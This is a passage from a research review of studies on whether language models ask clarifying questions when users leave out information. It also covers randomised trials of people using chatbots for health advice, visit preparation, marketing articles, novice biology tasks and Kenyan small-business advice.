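Asking questions recovered much, but not all, of the performance lost when information was missing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, although GPT-5.2 asked in more attempts and with more questions each time. A judging model found that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite fault most often, asking too little in 31% of such attempts.

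The same model can behave very differently on another kind of task. On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and being able to ask did not improve its results. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with the complete instructions. Because behavior varies by task, a single figure for how often a model asks would not predict how it responds to a question about a railing.

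Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because the agents then made confident but wrong assumptions. When the detail was deleted entirely, they sometimes noticed that it was missing. Novices are likely to use vague phrases, since "my deck" sounds specific enough to the person who owns the deck.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask less when the penalty for asking is higher, as they should. A model built structures from coloured blocks by following instructions, some of which left out a colour or a number. It gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. A wrong guess therefore scored 20 points less than a right one, so by the ask-or-answer rule, the model should ask when the obvious guess is right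 less than 75% of the time.

The instructions came from two simulated speakers. With "Pia", the obvious guess was always right, so a model should learn not to ask. With "Lisa", it was right for only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions, so a model should learn to ask every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, which was close to ideal for Lisa but lost it nearly 60 points with Pia. Claude Opus 4.5 also treated the two almost alike. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73% of the structures correctly, compared with 86% for Gemini and 89% for Claude.

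In a separate experiment without questions, GPT-5.1 distinguished between the speakers, reporting less confidence after incomplete instructions from Lisa than after similar ones from Pia. In a trial run with no penalty for questions, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Both results suggest that models often detect a gap but are poor at weighing the penalty for asking about it.

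An earlier study of legal advice found that the same system asked unnecessary questions and missed useful ones. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) built a tool for tenants in Missouri who wanted free legal help. Its language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read a legal aid office's rules and the tenant's description of the problem, then either said whether the tenant probably qualified or asked a follow-up question. An experienced lawyer reviewed 11 conversations in which the researchers had played tenants who revealed information a little at a time. The lawyer judged the result correct in 73% of the conversations but found that the tool had missed useful follow-up questions in 63%.

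These percentages represent about eight and seven conversations, marked by one person. The lawyer was also used to collecting enough detail to decide whether to take a case, whereas the tool only had to decide whether the tenant should wait in the telephone queue. When the researchers tested eight models on first replies to written scenarios, the most common error was asking an unnecessary question, which happened 83 times in 384 replies. The models wrongly turned a tenant away only three times.

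Some of the "unnecessary" questions may have been good. In one scenario, a landlord threatened to throw out a tenant with a support animal. GPT-4 Turbo asked which city the tenant lived in and whether the landlord had filed for eviction. The researchers had marked the case as one to reject, but they later found that the outcome depended on the city, because a tenant at risk of eviction in Kansas City qualifies even before the case reaches court.

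### Why training may favour a direct answer

Developers train chatbots partly on the preferences of raters, who read a conversation and choose the better of two possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this makes models less likely to ask for missing information. "36 inches" looks like a finished answer, while "Which state is the house in?" gives the rater no answer. A rater who doesn't know that California is different can't see that the question could prevent a wrong answer.

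Their remedy is to score a reply by where the conversation leads. Suppose ten people with high decks on two-story houses ask about the railing, and two of them live in California. The method would score three possible replies as follows:

| Reply | What happens next | People who get the right height |
|---|---|---|
| "36 inches" | The conversation ends | 8 of 10 |
| "Which state is the house in?" | Each person replies and gets a height for their state | 10 of 10 |
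| "What wood is the deck made of?" | Each person replies and still gets 36 inches | 8 of 10 |

The question about the state beats the direct answer, and the question about wood ties with the direct answer. The method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, so the model learns not to ask questions that change nothing. The method has no other penalty for asking, so a question that helped one person in a thousand would still beat the direct answer, even if a wrong answer would do that person very little harm.

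Zhang and colleagues tried this on three small open models, using short factual questions that often had several right answers. GPT-4 played the users in the final test. The scores, out of 100, combine the share of acceptable answers that a model found with the share of its own answers that were acceptable.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
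| Always ask, learning from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by a model of single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, replies ranked by the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by the answer that followed added four to six points over ranking them by ratings of single replies. This supports part of the training account, because it shows that single-reply ratings are poor at picking out useful questions. It doesn't show that these ratings make models answer instead of asking, because both rankings compared questions only with other questions.

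The gains may also come partly from the simulated users, who knew the answer they were supposed to receive. With Llama 3, asking raised the score on ambiguous questions by 12.5 points, but it also raised the score on clear ones by 11.7. Clear questions have no missing fact to recover, so something else must have helped. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a user who knows the answer can still give a useful hint, which a homeowner trying to find out the height can't do.

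Deciding when to ask remained difficult. The models in the last row asked a question a little more than half the time and lost most of the benefit of always asking. The Llama 2 version matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random choice.

Later methods train the decision to ask and the wording of the question separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that instructions without training made models ask about everything or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Its training method rewards a question if the user's reply makes the right answer more probable, and separately rewards asking only when the request is ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asks for clarification on about 86% of vague instructions and correctly decides whether to ask on about 84% of all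 instructions, vague and complete. Other methods that asked at similar rates made noticeably worse decisions, so the rate alone is a weak guide to how well a method decides when to ask.

### Learning to ask within a limit

Users will only answer so many questions, so a model also needs to learn which ones to ask first. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied this with requests for pictures in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, asked a simulated user questions and then wrote a full description. Training rewarded the model according to the share of hidden details that its description recovered.

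When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. The training therefore taught the model to ask better questions without making it better at guessing.

The trained model still recovered 69% of the details from simulated users who stopped answering at an unpredictable point. Training with such users brought no advantage, although the researchers had expected it to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. When the trained models could choose when to stop, they asked too few questions, as models had on the logic problems, and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

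Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a picture, wrote a request for it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The results were slightly closer to the target picture with the trained model than with the untrained one. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

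However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the whole exchange contained more text even though it took less time. The participants could also look at the picture whenever they needed to, while a novice asked about a slope or a blood pressure reading may have no picture to consult.

### The case against asking more

Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and loss of trust as drawbacks of asking users questions, and they tried to make an agent take these into account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. Those 124 questions still produced about two-thirds of the improvement in partial progress on the tasks, so many of the extra questions added little.

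People may also stop answering before the model has what it needs. In the picture study, participants could earn a bonus for good results, but half of the rounds ended after three answers or fewer. Three answers are just enough for the simplified railing question, if the model asks about the right things. The participants may have stopped because they thought they had said enough, rather than because they were tired. That would be reassuring for people with a picture in front of them, but a novice who doesn't know which facts matter can't easily judge when they have said enough.

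A model can avoid some questions by finding the facts itself. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to distinguish facts they can find by searching from facts only the user can supply. Given the county, a chatbot can look up which edition of the building code applies, so it needs to ask the user only about the deck.

The hardest objection to answer is that some users can't supply the missing fact at all. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated users who knew every detail and made no mistakes, so the scores measure how well a model asks when the replies are reliable. Novices will sometimes reply "I don't know" or give a confident wrong answer, and a model trained with perfect users has been trained on few examples of either. Trials in which health agents question members of the public come closer to testing how models handle such replies.

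## Randomised trials of the public seeking health advice

Unlike simulated users, real people have to decide what to mention and work out what the reply means for them. The largest experiments with untrained people are about health, and researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to different chatbots or to no chatbot.

### An Oxford trial with ten invented illnesses

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill at home. Each participant received one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios described symptoms, habits and medical history, including irrelevant details that participants had to filter out. Participants chose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named every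 medical condition that had influenced their choice.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right service. Four other doctors listed the conditions they would consider in each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from the combined lists, even if it also named wrong ones.

Three groups of participants used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models.

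| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 48% comes from the odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had flagged.

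The results for choosing a service were different. The models alone chose the wrong service 44% of the time, and involving people raised the error rate by only about 12 points. Most of these errors would therefore have occurred even if every user had given the model the whole scenario. People in all four groups tended to choose a service that wasn't urgent enough.

Bean and colleagues write in a summary on their institute's website that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". This was true in the trial for naming conditions, but the chatbot users chose a service about as well as the control group.

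The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may do better with an incomplete description, but they don't necessarily give better advice on urgency. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models without human users and found no overall improvement.

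### Following the right answer through the conversation

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots mentioned, which shows how many right answers were lost before the chatbot made its suggestions and how many were lost afterwards.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
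| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| The user's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

When given the whole scenario, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with a person, they did so in about 69%. Fewer than 35% of the users' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by 26 points (28%) when the models had to converse with a person, and by at least another 34 points (half of what remained) between the conversation and the user's final answer.

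If every user had passed on the whole scenario, a relevant condition would have come up 95% of the time. If half of those suggestions had still failed to reach the final answer, users would have scored about 48%, roughly the same as the control group. If users had described their symptoms no better than they did, but had included every correct suggestion in their final answers, they would have scored about 69%.

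These figures describe the losses but don't prove what caused them, because nobody randomly varied how much participants typed or how the chatbots presented their suggestions. A model with all the facts might have given one clear answer instead of several possibilities, and more users might then have adopted it. The models tested alone were also asked directly to name conditions, whereas a user who asks only whether to see a doctor can get good advice without a diagnosis. Some users may also have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned but they already knew about.

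The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users wrote down 1.33 conditions on average, and 39% of these were on the lists, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A list of possible illnesses is like a conditional answer because readers have to work out which part applies to them, and these users mostly couldn't.

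The answer form may also have lowered scores. Participants had to name all the relevant conditions, and anyone who copied out every condition the chatbot suggested would have scored about 69%. Many wrote down just one. Some of them may have understood the chatbot's advice but kept their answer short because the survey paid only £2.25.

Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

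### What the users typed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information that the chatbot needed to identify the condition. Users added symptoms later in seven of the 16, either because the chatbot asked or of their own accord.

The scenarios gave these users every fact in writing, so they can't have left facts out because they didn't know them. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to describe them carefully, but they don't have a written summary, so it is hard to say which group would leave out more. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete opening messages could be anywhere from about a third to about 70%.

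Some of the chatbots' errors had little to do with what the user left out. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Without asking which country the user was in, one chatbot gave part of a US phone number and then recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although the trial took place in the UK.

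Two users with the bleeding scenario sent very similar messages and got opposite advice. In the message reported in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the user described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. The other user was told to get emergency care. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a well-known reason to get help urgently, so the first user's message already contained the facts needed to recommend emergency care.

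Users also used the chatbots in unhelpful ways. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. Two seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted them. A few did notice mistakes and redirected the conversation.

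A doctor would have taken more control of these conversations. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) rates the longest of them on a scale designed for doctors and reports weaknesses in how the models structured the exchange. It argues that these weaknesses arise because a long conversation, unlike a single reply, requires a model to plan ahead and react to what the person says.

People with medical training seem to benefit much more from a model than the public does. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases and scoring differed from those in the Oxford trial, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the training helped.

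### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Developers often test medical models with exam questions, which cost much less than a trial. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, drawn from a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. They scored higher on the exam than their users did in the trial in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a service. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. A model's exam score for a scenario was almost no help in predicting how well its users would do on it.

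Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models in 300 conversations.

| Who consulted the models | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients also varied much less than people did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Simulated patients and people named the right condition in different scenarios, and their scores for choosing a service were only weakly related.

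When GPT-4o is instructed to have no medical knowledge, it can still identify which facts a doctor would want and which of two suggested illnesses fits better. The human participants found both tasks hard. Experiments in which simulated users answer clarifying questions probably share this problem, so they are a poor guide to how many real users would reach the right answer.

### Letting the chatbot lead the interview

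If people leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, a chatbot that asks about them should do better than one that waits. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this on people with real symptoms. Google ran the study in its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026, using its own Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The 13,917 participants were randomly divided among five versions of a chatbot:

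| Version | How it ran the conversation |
|---|---|
| User-led | Answered health questions and listed possible diagnoses, but left the user to decide what to mention |
| Fixed questions | Asked standard questions about where the symptoms were, when they began, how bad they were and what made them better or worse |
| Flexible questions | Sought the same information in its own words and could skip questions that didn't apply |
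| Free questions, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses after every reply |
| Free questions, final list | Chose its own questions and gave its list only at the end |

The researchers asked participants what diagnosis a health professional had given them, and asked again two weeks later. The chatbot's answer counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its five most likely diagnoses.

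All four question-led versions were correct for more people than the user-led one. The two based on standard medical questions were correct for 77.5% of people, and the two that chose their own questions for 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues put the average advantage over the user-led version at 27.57%. If they mean percentage points, the user-led version was correct for about 47% of people; if they mean a relative gain, it was correct for about 59%.

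This trial is the best evidence so far that asking questions recovers facts that people would otherwise leave out. Participants described their own illnesses and were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the chatbot, all using the same model. A fixed list of questions worked at least as well as questions the model made up as it went, so the chatbot didn't need to be good at spotting what was missing. Doctors have had a long time to work out what to ask, though a similar list for deck railings would need only a few lines.

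The accuracy figures come from a small part of the sample. Only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a usable diagnosis, and clinicians checked 517 of those cases. Before the clinicians saw the conversations, a Gemini model removed those with too little information for any diagnosis. A user-led chatbot probably produces more such conversations, so removing them probably hid part of its disadvantage.

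The question-led versions could also have had an advantage because some participants already had a diagnosis when they opened the chat. A longer interview gives these people more chances to repeat what their doctor told them, and the chatbot would get credit for the doctor's diagnosis.

The clinicians also wrote their own lists of five after reading the conversations, and another clinician ranked the lists without knowing who had written which. That clinician ranked the chatbot's list first more than half the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and the chatbot's list was more likely to include the reported diagnosis. This doesn't show that the chatbot would beat a doctor at a real appointment, because the clinicians hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't look anything up. But both had the same facts, so what the users had typed was enough to support a better answer than the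 clinicians gave. The chatbot's lead was largest in the conversations where the clinicians were unsure of their own lists.

The study didn't measure what participants believed afterwards. Its outcome resembles the middle row of the Oxford table, where a relevant condition came up in the conversation. In the Oxford trial, half of the right suggestions didn't make it into participants' answers, and a list of five diagnoses gives the reader more to choose from than the two or so that the Oxford chatbots typically mentioned. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users, but by the breakdown above, more than half of the drop came after the chatbot had made its suggestions.

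### Whether people answer the questions

A chatbot's questions only help if the user answers them. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), another Google study, Sayres, Hao and colleagues interviewed people while they used chatbots to ask about their own health. Eight of the first ten preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. One participant said this version felt like talking to a doctor.

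A later version gave long answers with the questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and others hadn't realised they were meant to reply. "They're just questions for me to ask myself", one participant said. The same people said they liked the long answers.

The researchers then moved the answer to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main column of the chat. In a randomised comparison, 130 people used this version and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot, one after the other. Only 8% of the ordinary chatbot's first replies included a specific question, compared with 88% of the redesigned chatbot's. People rated the redesigned chatbot as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference about which of the two they would use for a future topic.

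The layout and the questions changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them people liked. It also measured only satisfaction, not whether the advice was right. Conversations with people who had symptoms to explain ran to about five turns instead of three, so most of these people seem to have been willing to answer a few questions.

### Preparing for an appointment

In October 2026, Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google published *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a trial of a chatbot that helps people prepare to see a doctor. They randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to one of three chatbots, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had only brief instructions, such as to stay on health topics and keep a summary. The other two led the user through a series of steps in which they asked about the visit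 and the person's health, explained what to expect, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary. One of these two gave shorter replies, but their results were similar, so the researchers combined them.

The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults. Three doctors rated a sample of 272 completed conversations without knowing how the study worked. Participants filled in a survey after 460 conversations.

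| Outcome | Control chatbot | Step-by-step chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors rated every step as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors rated the topics and summary as suited to the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Doctors rated every step as safe | 96.4% | 93.7% (no significant difference) |
| Participant felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Participant felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

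The step-by-step chatbots did better than the control chatbot on everything in the table except safety. They differed from the control in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to their questions alone. Asking about the patient's situation was the step they did least thoroughly. The doctors rated the chatbots' questions as comprehensive in about 75% of conversations, compared with 64% for the control. The researchers say they designed the chatbots to collect only enough information to tailor the later steps, not to take a full medical history.

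Nobody knows whether the preparation changed what happened at the appointment. Two weeks later, 59 people reported having seen a doctor, only 13 of them from the control group. About 70% in each group had raised the topics the chatbot suggested. With so few people, the trial could have missed even a large difference.

The participants' ratings showed no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. The test was for a correlation stronger than 0.3, so a weaker one may exist, but feeling well prepared was not a reliable sign of being well prepared. This matters because much of the evidence about health chatbots comes from surveys. A September 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care, which relied mostly on people's reports of their own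 views and use.

More than 40% of the conversations in the visit-preparation trial ended before the last step, and the doctors rated only completed ones. The ratings therefore exclude anyone who gave up because the chatbot kept asking the wrong things. The dropout rate was about the same for all the chatbots, so dropout is less likely to explain the difference between them.

This trial is one of the newest, but it used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. No trial of the public using models from late 2026 appears to have been published. Those models may ask better questions and make fewer medical errors, but it is not known whether their users understand and adopt the advice any better.

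### Teaching the user or informing the doctor

Two large Chinese trials tested other ways to keep facts from getting lost. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, taught people how to talk to a chatbot. All 2,113 participants, from 11 provinces, consulted the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini. Half first had access to short lessons, with videos of up to 30 seconds, on skills such as starting and steering a conversation.

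The group with lessons had longer conversations (about 1,500 words, compared with 1,220). Raters read the conversations and scored how well each person recognised their own health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with lessons and 2.34 without. Even with lessons, the average was below the designers' target of 3.5, set in earlier testing. The gain from lessons was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people, and smaller in the countryside than in cities. Every group used a chatbot, and the main outcome was a judgment of the conversation, so the trial can't show whether anyone made a better decision.

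*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at two hospitals in western China. The 2,069 patients were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to talk to it with a staff member's help, or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took the patient's history in about three and a half minutes and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

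Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4), and these patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Help from staff made no significant difference. The specialists rated the reports 3.7 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.7 for the usual reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. In this arrangement, the chatbot collects the facts and a specialist interprets them, so patients don't have to choose among the possible diagnoses themselves. However, the trial's main outcomes were time and ease, not whether the diagnoses were right.

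In a smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a Google system interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a clinic in Boston. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. The study had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The clinicians also received the system's list before seeing the patients, which may have influenced their diagnoses and increased the agreement.

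## Randomised trials of novices doing specialised work

People in the health trials mostly had to decide where to go for help. Other experiments gave novices a specialist's job, such as writing articles for a financial firm or replying to a child who got a sum wrong, and compared their work with a specialist's. With a model's help, the novices sometimes matched the specialists and occasionally beat them.

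### Writing another department's articles

Web analysts at IG, a British trading company, write articles about investing for its website. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI tool would let other employees do this job equally well.

The experiment had 78 participants, according to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. Twelve were web analysts. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who worked in the same department but didn't write articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers chose at random who could use IG's own AI tool. IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average grades:

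| Group | Outline, without AI | Outline, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With the tool, even the technology specialists wrote better outlines than the web analysts did without it. The marketing specialists also wrote articles about as good as the web analysts'. But the technology specialists' articles were no better than the ones their colleagues wrote unaided, which averaged 3.42. (Rand gives 3.42 as their grade with the tool, which hardly changes the picture.)

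People with the tool also worked faster, taking 23 minutes on average to outline an article instead of 63, and 22 minutes to write it instead of 87. If the technology specialists saved as much time as everyone else, they wrote articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time.

Bojinov, one of the researchers, explains the difference between the two tasks in Candelon and Bojinov (2026), *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*. An outline follows a template of headings and keywords, and even a novice can judge whether a suggested heading makes sense. An article requires many small decisions about tone and emphasis. The technology specialists edited the tool's text as if it were technical documentation. They cut the "marketing spin", made articles too short to do well in search engines, and removed the lines that invited readers to take the next step. One data scientist admitted, "I added random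 stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

These edits resemble misapplied answers, except that the person made the mistake, not the model. "Be brief and direct" is a good rule for documentation, but it was wrong for an article meant to bring in customers. The technology specialists probably knew the article's purpose but not how that purpose should change the writing.

According to Harvard Business Review, many technology specialists instead simply pasted the tool's text into their articles. If editing made the articles worse, novices should leave a model's text alone. But if pasting was the problem, the tool's own text was mediocre and the marketing specialists must have improved it, which suggests that novices should edit it too. Grading some unedited articles from the tool would show which explanation is right.

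The sample is too small to support much more than the general pattern. Charter, a publication about the workplace, notes the "very small sample size" and the narrow set of tasks. If the researchers split the 12 web analysts evenly, only six used the tool, and one executive giving one of them a 5 instead of a 3 could raise the group's average by as much as a third of a point. The near-tie between marketing specialists and web analysts therefore doesn't show that they were equally good. The researchers also didn't assign people to occupations at random, so the technology specialists may have written worse articles because they knew less about marketing, or because people who dislike writing tend to choose other jobs.

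### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 found a much larger contrast between types of work. Both were about biology that could be useful for research or for causing harm, and compared novices who had language models from around mid-2025 with novices who had only ordinary internet resources.

In the first trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Experts had taken four of the eight tests without models, and the novices with models outscored them on three of those four.

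A person with no biology training who beats experts in their own subject has gained a lot from the model, though the result needs some qualification. The fourfold figure probably isn't a plain ratio of average scores, because the largest rise on any single test was also only about fourfold. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Some of the novices also had experience in testing models or writing prompts.

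The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the novices weren't using the models as well as they could. Bean and colleagues also found that the models scored higher alone in the Oxford health trial, but people in that trial did no better with a model than without one.

In the second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

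So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large benefit. If ten people with models had finished instead of four, compared with five in the other group, the difference could still have been due to chance. The group with models did better on other measures. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the group with models had a higher completion rate. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have made success less likely.

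A small benefit at each step can easily go undetected if a trial only counts how many people finish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the work has ten steps and a novice has a 75% chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of finishing rises to about 11%. In a group of 77, about eight people would finish instead of four, a difference that a trial of this size would probably miss.

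Written and physical work also require different things of the novice. A written test describes the case, as the architects' exam did, and requires a text answer, which a model can produce. A novice could copy the question into the model and its reply onto the answer sheet without understanding either. Because the models often did better alone than with novices, copying would have improved some of the scores.

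Novices in a laboratory have to come up with their own questions. They must notice that something looks wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, and then carry out its advice by hand. Photographs can make up for some of what a novice fails to describe, and 60% of participants with access to a model uploaded images. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues analysed this, participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed.

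Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show how to do a movement and what the result should look like, which takes a lot of words to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

The models often got technical details wrong in one part of the work, and even a skilled technician who followed the models' instructions there would have failed. The need for practical skill therefore doesn't explain all the failures. The two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and criteria for success, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap came from the physical work.

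### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

Running a business also takes more than a good plan on paper, and the owner has to decide which advice to act on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who sold food or clothes, farmed, or ran other small businesses. The researchers gave 322 of the entrepreneurs, chosen at random, a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. They asked everyone about their revenue and profit three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards, between May and November 2023.

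The assistant had no clear effect on average. Otis and colleagues then split the entrepreneurs by whether their businesses had performed below or above the median before the trial. With the assistant, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse than similar businesses without it. The stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

These results are for subgroups, so they are less reliable than a result for everyone. There is better evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses than that it helped stronger ones. After a correction for making several comparisons, the p-value was 0.02 for the harm, 0.09 for the benefit and 0.02 for the difference between the two groups. A p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the assistant made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The effects didn't clearly differ by gender or by how often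 the entrepreneurs used ChatGPT, so a lack of practice with chatbots probably doesn't explain the harm to owners of weaker businesses.

Owners of weak and strong businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that everyone received both generic suggestions, such as advertising or lowering prices, and ideas tailored to their business. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to act on the generic ones, cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which often reduced their margins.

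One entrepreneur in the trial sold motorcycle parts and was losing customers, even though the owner said competitors' prices and quality were the same. "Lower your prices" is good advice for a shop that is losing customers because it charges too much, but the assistant had only what the owner had typed, which didn't explain why these customers were leaving. Asking a few of them could have revealed the reason, and an owner who didn't think to ask might have misapplied the advice by cutting prices anyway.

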